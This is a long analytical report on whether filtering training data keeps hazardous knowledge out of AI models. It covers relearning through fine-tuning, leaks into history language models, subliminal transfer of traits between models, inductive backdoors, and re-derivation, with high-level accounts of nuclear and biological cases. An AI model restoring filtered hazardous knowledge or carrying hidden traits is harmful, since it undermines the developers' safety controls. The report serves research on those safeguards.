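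The example is artificial, but the researchers also tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. Two models with different weights can give identical answers to every question yet learn at different speeds. The researchers altered the unfiltered model's weights without changing any of its answers. Before the change, it needed 125 training updates to get 60 percent of its training questions right. Afterward it needed 225, while the filtered model needed 150. The unfiltered model had become slower to learn than the filtered one without losing any knowledge. The researchers could also speed up the filtered model without changing its answers, until it did as well on its training questions as the original unfiltered model.

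They conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the models happened to represent knowledge. That conclusion is too strong, because they trained each model for only 293 updates, while O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 steps. On questions outside the training set, the faster version of the filtered model also scored 54 percent, compared with 60 percent for the original unfiltered model. With three runs of each, that difference could be due to chance or to a remaining effect of the filter.

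The researchers' mathematical point does not depend on this experiment. A perfect filter would show what was missing from a model's training data, but a developer would need separate evidence to promise that the model will be slow to learn the subject. The researchers say that filtering may still slow relearning in practice.

### Biology models that trained further

Some of the clearest evidence on whether the gap lasts comes from models trained on genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary writing. Their developers often publish the weights. According to the abstract of *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, filtering the training data is the usual precaution for genome models, but nobody knew how well it withstood further training. The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model, left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.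 The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting features of viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. On one task, increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

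In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss in one test, so an average across all viruses can make a filter look more thorough than it is.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, which restored nearly all the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing for the largest model, and less for smaller ones. The cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but the researchers didn't test any, and they trained only one model of each kind. They also didn't count the cost of finding the data, which is low here because most of it is public. And they measured how well the models made predictions about proteins, not whether anyone could use them to do harm.

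The evidence on Evo 2 itself is less certain. Other researchers improved some of its abilities by training it on the excluded material. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how good it would have been without the filter, so these results do not show how much of the gap closed. According to the abstract of *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, genome models can regain excluded knowledge quickly in some cases, and some of the relevant signal may already be present before any further training. The second finding is a separate problem because it concerns what a model can infer from the permitted data, not how fast it relearns.

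GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis from an AI policy institute, concludes that filtering an open biology model slows or deters misuse but does not block it. That is a fair reading of these results. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to train them on dangerous tasks, may also be necessary. Their results are encouraging for data controls, because their models relied on data from a particular viral family to do well on it and did not simply generalise from other families.

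### What developers say they filter

Developers of general-purpose models disclose much less than these researchers do. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they checked the result. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories used "basic data filtering" for safety. The statements cited in these two papers date from 2024 and 2025, so they are poor evidence of what went into the newest models.

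Training data described as filtered may still contain hazardous science. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among the safety work on a new language model. Beam's developers removed sexual material and sensitive personal data, as well as duplicate passages to make the model less likely to memorise them. They say future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. The report's description of the filter does not mention removing hazardous science.

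These are sensible precautions, but they address different problems from the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Comparing two models trained on "filtered" data requires knowing which subjects the developers targeted, what share of the text they removed, and the filter's recall on each subject. An outsider cannot estimate how many hazardous documents got through without knowing the recall and roughly how much hazardous text there was before filtering.

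## How does excluded material get into a filtered training set?

A developer who can search the whole training text may still not know how much hazardous material a filter missed, partly because nobody can say exactly where a hazardous subject begins. Such failures are easier to see in history language models, which are meant to be trained only on text written before a chosen date. If the cutoff is the end of 1930, all later events are excluded, whatever the subject, and testers can take harmless questions from any encyclopedia. A model might predict another great war from older books, but it could hardly work out the title and year of a later act of Congress. If it gives them correctly, later text has almost certainly leaked into the training set.

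*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues used a classifier that looks for anachronistic sequences of words to catch later documents, but it missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version clearly contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and of his New Deal laws. The larger model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but both of these models contain information from after 1930.

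In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much later knowledge had leaked into their model, TypewriterLM. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 percent of them from books in Harvard's library. The researchers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, then removed those whose descriptions revealed the year and those a modern model could not answer, which left 1,744. They asked several history models about each event and when it happened. Strict scoring required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while relaxed scoring required only the detail.

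On events after its own cutoff, no model scored above 0.1 percent on the strict criterion or 0.9 percent on the relaxed one. But most of the models also knew few events from before their cutoffs. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, got no strict marks even for earlier events, so its clean record on later ones does not show that later material was kept out of its training set. On events before their cutoffs, the best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2 percent right, and the conversational version of talkie got 34.5 percent. Luo and colleagues caution that leaks show up mainly in models capable enough to recall what they have read.

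Comparing the two kinds of recall is therefore more informative. TypewriterLM answered correctly for one of 1,168 forbidden events (0.1 percent) and about 36 of 576 permitted ones (6.2 percent). It was roughly 70 times less likely to answer correctly about a forbidden event, but this ratio is very uncertain because it depends on a single correct answer.

The test also missed leaks that researchers already knew about. The conversational version of talkie scored zero on the strict criterion, although it had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933 in a previous run. Asking about each event only once can therefore understate what a model knows. Scores on the relaxed criterion could be too high, because a model can sometimes guess a plausible detail from the question.

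### Wrong dates and later additions

Most history models rely on library catalogues for their dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and shows how unreliable these dates can be. Among nearly 4,000 scans from outside the Polish digital libraries, 13 came from lending collections that hold modern editions. The catalogue's date field identified none of them. Searching the text itself worked better, finding 331 documents in the full collection that contained the word "Hitler". Kocur removed 3,733 documents, or 2.47 percent of the text, most of them because they seemed too recent.

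Searching for telltale words also raised false alarms. "Stalin" was already a surname in the Polish press in 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and an encyclopedia seemed to mention the year 1989 because scanning software had misread 1289. Kocur had to read candidate words in context and dropped more than half of them. A word list for a hazardous subject needs the same checking.

Many old Chinese books have no publication date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted a model of Chinese from before 1840 and at first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting collection had very little text from after 1644 but included twentieth-century works. Liu then had a language model classify most of the 14,934 candidate books from their titles, categories and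 opening characters, and kept 12,262.

A filter for hazardous biology does not depend on dates, so these mistakes are specific to history models. But a developer who excluded genetic sequences by the species name in a database would similarly miss mislabelled entries.

Journals cause a less obvious dating error, because a catalogue may list every volume under the year the series began. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to this error. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and its training text included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. The first version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

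These explanations are plausible but not certain. The mineral report dates the republic's declaration to 18 October, while the model's answer was 27 November. The researchers have not yet found the source of a third leak, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. A hazard filter could make a comparable mistake if it approved a whole journal or website as harmless without checking individual articles.

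Even a correct date may apply to only part of a book. The Polish library Wolne Lektury files a translation under the period of the original work, and Kocur found 90 documents in the finished collection that were certainly too recent, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. The 90 documents make up 0.04 percent of the text, and Kocur puts the upper limit for later text from this library at 0.38 percent.

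New editions of old books also bring in prefaces and footnotes. One medical classic in Liu's final collection still has 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu also mentions a smaller Chinese model with a cutoff of 1424, whose author later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19 percent of its documents.

Hazardous material can enter a filtered training set in much the same way, as a quotation, an appendix or a few paragraphs in a harmless book. Rathi and Radford's token filtering could remove the passage and keep the book, but only if the classifier recognises the passage.

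Libraries and scanning companies also leave marks in the text. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, while TimeCapsuleLLM still sometimes produces "Digitized by Google". These marks are out of place in a model that is supposed to be Victorian, but the model learns almost nothing from them, so a hazard filter doesn't need to remove them.

### Tools that bring the knowledge back

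Transcription software can introduce later knowledge into a document that originally contained none. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, for the same amount of computing. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 percent. Newer software based on language models that can read images is more accurate, but the researchers found that it tends to "hallucinate modern facts" into the text. They are now building their own transcription software for historical documents.

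Scanned scientific papers could have the same problem. If a page is hard to read, a transcription model whose training data covered the hazardous subject might fill in the missing words correctly. Conventional transcription software could instead garble a technical term, and a filter that uses a word list could then miss it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for a hazardous subject.

Further training after pretraining is a more common source of leaks, because the ready-made examples used to teach a model to answer questions are full of modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used one version of Claude to judge its answers and another as its partner in practice conversations, which they concede influenced its behaviour. After this kind of training, the smaller version of talkie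 wrote in numbered lists, like an article on the modern web.

Later facts may also have entered the training data. Relaxed recall of forbidden events rose from 0.3 percent in the original talkie to 0.9 percent in the conversational version. But relaxed recall of permitted events also rose, from 8.8 to 53.3 percent, so the training probably helped mainly by making the model better at answering questions. These figures cannot show whether any of the later facts came from Claude.

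Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule. Every word in their example answers had to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from small changes of form and a short list of words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected answers that broke it. Claude still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked. This is a reasonable compromise because a question usually reveals less than an answer, but it does not remove modern influence completely.

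A modern model used as a filter can also let excluded material through if its instructions are slightly wrong. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models for economic research whose developers kept only "timeless" examples for fine-tuning. They asked a small OpenAI model whether each text stated facts that could become outdated. The instructions gave, as an example of acceptable text, a sentence about a feature introduced in React 18, a programming tool released in 2022. That fact will never become outdated, but it would leak later knowledge into any model with an earlier cutoff.

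Fine-tuning matters at least as much for hazardous knowledge as it does for history. Commercial developers routinely fine-tune their models, often on text that other models wrote. A developer could filter the pretraining text very well and then reintroduce the excluded subject by fine-tuning on example answers from an unfiltered model. Running the same filter over the fine-tuning data would catch the obvious cases.

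Search tools can bring excluded facts into the context window even if the weights contain none. Researchers who test whether AI can forecast events often use questions that already have answers, and limit the model's web searches to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such date filters on almost 400 questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Searches returned at least one page with major information from after the question opened for 71 percent of questions with Google's filter and 81 percent with DuckDuckGo's.

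The share is so high partly because each question retrieved roughly 100 pages. About a third of the pages contained some later information. Some websites had updated an old page, and others displayed a wrong date. One article from 2016 contained no later facts, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A search tool that blocks hazardous pages by title or main subject could miss a box like this too.

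### Checking what is left

After cleaning the Chinese collection, Liu searched it for the same late reign names and modern scholars' names that the cleaning rules had used. The search found almost none that mattered, which showed only that the rules had run. A second search with different markers found 14 dates from the 1840s, afterwords from 1914 and 1921, and at least four whole books that appear to date from after the cutoff. A developer checking a hazard filter should likewise search for terms that were not on its word list.

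Tests on the finished model were less sensitive. Liu measured how surprising accounts of each year's events were to Lüshi-1840, relative to a modern model. This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while other modern models showed almost no difference between the periods. When Liu added later court records and other late books to the training data for smaller versions of the model, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16, although the additions increased the text by only 2.7 percent. The method can therefore detect a modest amount of text if it bears directly on the test. But none of Liu's tests on the model would have revealed the material that the second search found.

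A test can also suggest a leak where there is none. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether the American economy had grown by more or less than 2 percent. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on later quarters, where random guessing would score 0.5. It could not have known those results, but its general expectations about dates and periods apparently partly matched them. The researchers therefore compare a suspect model with models that can't know the answers, instead of with random guessing.

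They also examined scores that estimate whether a model trained on a document by measuring how predictable the model finds the text. These scores mostly sorted documents by period and type. For OLMo-2, whose training data researchers can search, the scores did not separate documents in the data from similar documents of the same year that were not in it. Searching the training text is much more reliable, but it is possible only when the developer allows it.

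### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could recognise most of the leaks described so far, but in subliminal learning the text may contain nothing to recognise. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues told one model (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model (the student) on these numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing about animals.

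Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it chooses. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which makes it favour owls too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it was producing the numbers, the preference hardly passed to the student. Preferences for animals whose instructions produced no effective shift did not transfer.

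Student models may pick up something closer to a topic than an opinion from their teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. When asked about an animal they loved, these students named a cat 39 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model.

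Researchers disagree about when this effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and usually also when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it with full fine-tuning, in a model of 160 million parameters, so the effect, though fragile, is not confined to LoRA.

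Tang and colleagues also showed that the teacher and student need not be the same model, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. When they were the same, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 percent did, typically by less than one percentage point.

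A preference for owls is harmless, so whether knowledge can pass this way matters more for a hazard filter. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and then trained students only on the teachers' number sequences. The students gained about 3 points on average. But one student gained 2 points even with numbers from a teacher that had not seen the questions, so the questions accounted for only about 1.5 points of its improvement. On an easier science test, the same student did almost 9 points better with the specially trained teacher. Students from another model family gained almost nothing on that test.

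In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found larger effects. They trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

The student in the first case could already count letters a little. To test something the student couldn't already do, the researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated mathematical function. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher predicted 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. But this worked only when the student was also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its most likely next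 words. A student trained on the text alone learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

None of these experiments involved hazardous knowledge. The closest comparison to a filtered model and its unfiltered twin comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested models with the same starting weights but different training text. Among these, 37 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by about 2 points. A detailed technical method is probably harder to pass on than a favourite animal. Still, a developer has good reason not to let the unfiltered twin write training data for the filtered model, even on unrelated subjects, because the developer could not rely on any text filter to catch the problem.

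## Can the missing knowledge be worked out from what remains?

Even if a filter removed every document about a hazardous subject, a model might still work the subject out from what is left, which is called re-derivation. There is much more evidence about how people do this than about how models do. The evidence on people includes an experiment that an American weapons laboratory ran on its own physicists.

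### A weapon design from the library

In spring 1964, Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of countries would follow the first four nuclear powers. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

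The National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, describes precautions much like those of a clean room. The physicists had to avoid classified information, and their report includes a section on what they already knew about nuclear weapons. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer might otherwise reveal something through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

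The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. A State Department notice later described the result as a workable design. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. One of the physicists remembered Frank saying that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

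Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, saw no evidence that the design would have worked. He pointed out that Livermore's reviewers had checked it with better computer programs, whose results differed from some of the physicists' figures, and that the reviewers thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The records released in 2025 weaken this objection because they show that Livermore itself called the experiment a success. But government censors removed the technical conclusions, and nobody ever built the weapon.

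Even if the design was sound, this was a single trial with an unusually able team. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could use the laboratory's computers, and their report lists possible security leaks at Livermore and in the open literature, so they may not have worked out everything themselves. They also produced only a design, and a country would still have needed an expensive industrial plant with several hundred staff to make the nuclear material.

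Unlike the scientists who built the first bomb, the physicists had the advantage of knowing from the start that one was possible. No filter is likely to remove that knowledge.

### Found in secret, then in public

Knowing that something is possible also mattered in the invention of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In the 1960s, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, thought this was obviously impossible, so he saw no reason to look for a method. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that an old report from the Bell telephone company changed his mind. It described a telephone system in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so an eavesdropper can't make out the speech. The system was impractical, but it showed that the two people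 did not need to share a secret if the recipient took part in the encryption.

Ellis proved in 1970 that written messages could work in a similar way. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. By then the methods had long been in public use, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described essentially Cocks's method in 1977.

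A later method of Williamson's, which Diffie and Hellman also found, shows how little someone needs to rediscover an idea. Suppose two people publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly chooses 3, calculates 2³, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly chooses 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 5. The first person then raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and each divides the result by 11. Both get the remainder 4, which they can use as their key. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5, but neither of the secret numbers. She could find numbers this small by trying every possibility, but with numbers hundreds of digits long that would take far too long.

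The method uses only arithmetic that was already in textbooks, so GCHQ could not have kept it from a mathematician who asked the right question. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) accepted that the outsiders had worked independently. Ellis's account gives this some support, because the outsiders also published a family of methods that GCHQ had not thought of. Those methods turned out to be weak, but the outsiders can't have got them from a leak.

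Examples like this are weak evidence of how often re-derivation happens, because nobody hears about the secrets that outsiders failed to rediscover. Patent lawsuits provide a larger sample. A patent holder does not have to prove copying, because it can sue even a company that came up with the same invention on its own. But evidence of copying can increase the damages and impress a jury, so patent holders have good reason to mention it when they have it.

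Cotropia and Lemley (2008), in *Copying in Patent Law*, found that copying is rarely alleged or proven in patent lawsuits. Only 21 of 193 lawsuits filed in two American districts between 2000 and 2007 included an allegation of copying, and only 60 included an allegation that the defendant had known about the patent before the lawsuit. Among 1,871 published decisions, 129 mentioned an allegation of copying, and courts found copying in 33 (1.76 percent of the total).

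These figures suggest that independent invention is common, but they do not measure it. Patents are public, and a company that read a patent and kept quiet about it would look the same in the data as a company that never saw it. A patent can also cover a broad idea, which is easier to arrive at than a detailed method.

Drugs and chemicals accounted for two-thirds of the findings of copying, while less than 1 percent of computing and software cases involved proof of copying. One reason may be that a programmer can often work out a solution at a desk, whereas finding a new drug takes years of experiments that a competitor would rather not repeat. But generic drug makers also copy openly because their business requires it, so the difficulty of rediscovering an invention doesn't fully explain the difference.

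### What the papers leave out

Some knowledge is hard to acquire even with the instructions at hand. In 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins began visiting laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from one.

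Collins attributed this to tacit knowledge, meaning skills and habits that people have but do not, and perhaps cannot, write down. In a 2021 interview with *Physics Today*, he gave the example that the laser needed a very short wire between the capacitor, a heavy electrical component, and the electrode above it. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram, which was correct but did not show the wire's length, naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire was then too long, and the laser did not work.

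Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found such precision impossible. Elsewhere, one team filed the electrodes roughly to shape and another used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

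Not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. Some scientists told Collins that they withheld details to stay ahead of competitors, and he thought the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. A fuller article might have been enough, but when one with scale drawings and part numbers appeared, an American team that set out to follow it telephoned its authors first to check the measurements. Collins also accepted that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything about it. Two European laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Apparently, people with the right skills could build the laser largely by themselves, though others struggled even with the papers.

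MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the same argument about the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and later designers would have to repeat much of the original process. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they pointed out that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

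That comparison overstates the importance of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that someone willing to take shortcuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly.

A comparison within the United States avoids this problem. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that when Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down. Their first two test weapons still failed, though partly because they were trying new designs. These failures are also a reason for caution about the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore judged a design that nobody tested.

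Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably does not stop it. The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over time. When biologists first used PCR, a technique for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine and biologists learn to operate it.

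### Reasoning and trial and error

The cryptographers and the laser builders differed mainly in how they could find their mistakes. A mathematician can check every step of the key exchange on paper, but a laser builder whose device doesn't work may not know which part is wrong. The cause may be something nobody thought to mention, such as the length of a wire.

Suppose a device depends on ten details that the published description leaves out, with three plausible options for each. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. If each combination were a small program, a computer could try them all in minutes, but a laboratory that tried one a day would need about 160 years. If the builders can see the effect of each detail separately, they need at most 30 trials. In both cases, an expert will rule out most of the options without trying them.

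Some facts cannot be worked out by reasoning. If the only way to learn how a substance behaves is to measure it, and a filter has removed every record of the measurement, someone has to repeat the measurement. Most hazardous subjects probably involve both reasoning and experiment. The Nth Country physicists could do many of their calculations at a desk, but they could not confirm the results there.

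### Piecing together scattered hints

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could infer a censored fact from indirect evidence in its training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on distances from well-known cities to a city identified by a code. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without being given the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

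No single training example is enough to identify the unknown city. Its distance from one known city puts it on a circle, its distance from another usually leaves two possible points, and a third distance decides between them. The model had to combine evidence from separate examples during training. Other models trained on individual coin tosses learned whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the mathematical function connecting them. But the results were unreliable, especially when the model was small or the hidden pattern was complicated.

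The model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to recognise which city the code stood for. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's life, none of which identified him by itself, and the model began to answer as Hitler. Again, it only had to recognise someone it already knew about. A filter for a hazardous subject is meant to remove what the model would need to recognise, so these experiments are better evidence that models can identify something they already know from indirect clues than that they can reconstruct a missing method.

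Models have more trouble combining two facts that are both new to them. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of a fictional person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. When the models were asked where the person's spouse was born, they did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, but could often answer if they wrote out the steps. This limit matters less for current models, which usually reason in writing before they answer a hard question.

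A model may also need surprisingly little direct evidence. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. GPT-2 learned this French from a small leak rather than by working it out. If a filtered model knows something about the excluded subject, it may have worked it out or read it in a few stray sentences, and the two could look the same from the outside.

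### A model from 1930 tries to program

History language models offer a cleaner test of whether missing knowledge can be worked out, because their training text was written before anyone had recorded the later discoveries. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on text from before 1931 on programming problems in Python, which was created decades later. The models were given a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem.

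They solved a few problems, far fewer than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Each correct program was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus.

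Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understood inverse functions. That is possible, but with 100 attempts, a success could easily be luck. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100. A person trying to program could run each attempt to see which one worked, so they would not have to rely on luck in quite the same way.

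The results improved slowly as the models got larger. Talkie is also small by current standards and learned from badly scanned text, so its failure to write longer programs is weak evidence of what a leading model could do in the same position.

Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter in a 1935 patent or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They mention a harder test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If a model passed, researchers would have to search its training text carefully before accepting the result, because later documents had got past talkie's filter, and a model that had learned the theory from one misdated physics book could appear to have rediscovered it.

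### Proofs that no training text contained

Much stronger models have found things that nobody knew. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof cannot have been in the training text, because no one had found it before.

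Another result went against what most of the training text would have suggested. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Over decades, mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible value is exactly 2.25. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered 2.

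These proofs show that a model can reach important conclusions that are not in its training text, but they don't show that it could do so with a whole field missing. OpenAI had no reason to hide the existing mathematics from its models, whereas a hazard filter would remove the earlier papers along with the result. Talkie's gaps are more like those of a filtered model, but it is a much weaker reasoner. Nobody appears to have removed a harmless branch of mathematics from a leading model's training text and asked the model to rebuild it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* don't answer the question either, because they were small and mostly answered multiple-choice questions, and a much larger model with hours to reason might do better.

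Filtering is therefore least likely to keep working in subjects where the remaining text supplies the premises and a computer can check the answer. Finding weaknesses in software or encryption is the clearest example. A developer could remove descriptions of known attacks, but would want to keep the mathematics and programming that an attack depends on. The model could test its own ideas by running them. Gary Davidian worked under similar conditions when he wrote NEC's replacement microcode in 15 days. As models get better at reasoning, filters in these subjects will probably delay them less and less.

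The proofs are much weaker evidence about laboratory work, because a computer can check a proof in minutes but can't tell from text alone whether an untried procedure will work. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models needed data from a viral family to do well on that family, as one would expect if the missing facts have to be measured.

Much laboratory skill was never in the training text, so its absence is an obstacle for anyone who relies on a model, whether or not the developer filtered anything. But a model may help people get past that obstacle with knowledge that no hazard filter would remove. Ordinary electronics explains why a long wire stopped Collins's lasers from working. If a builder had described the device to a model trained on electronics, the model might have suggested checking the wire. The builder's description would have supplied the observation missing from the published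 papers, and the builder could have reported the result of each new attempt. The builder would still have had to do the experiments, and the model could not have made those go much faster.

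## Can a developer show that a model never learned something?

A developer who says that a model never learned a hazardous subject could mean any of four things: the training data contained no text about it, the finished model does not hold the knowledge, the model cannot produce it when asked, or nobody could soon teach it to the model. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that works out a method from ordinary science holds knowledge that no training document contained. A model that has only learned to refuse still holds the knowledge. A model may also forget a fact that appeared once, early in training.

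Each claim therefore needs different evidence. To show that a text was not in the data, a developer needs complete records of training, including fine-tuning, and someone has to search them. To show that the model does not hold the knowledge, testers need to question it in several ways and compare it with a model that did see the material. To show that the model can't produce the knowledge, skilled people need to try hard to get it out, using the documents and tools that real users would have. To support a claim about later learning, the developer needs to run fine-tuning experiments with a stated budget. Perfect records cannot replace those experiments, because a model with no information about the excluded data may still learn it quickly, as Rosati and colleagues proved.

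### When does a text count as training data?

Web pages get quoted, reformatted and partly copied, so even a claim about what the training data contains needs a definition. Developers usually look for shared *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. If each word is a token, "the wire must be very short" contains four 3-grams, starting with "the wire must". A training document containing "the wire must be kept short" shares two of those 3-grams, but no 5-grams. The first sentence would count as part of the training data if *n* is 3, but not if *n* is 5. Meta used runs of eight tokens when it checked whether test questions appeared in Llama 3's training data.

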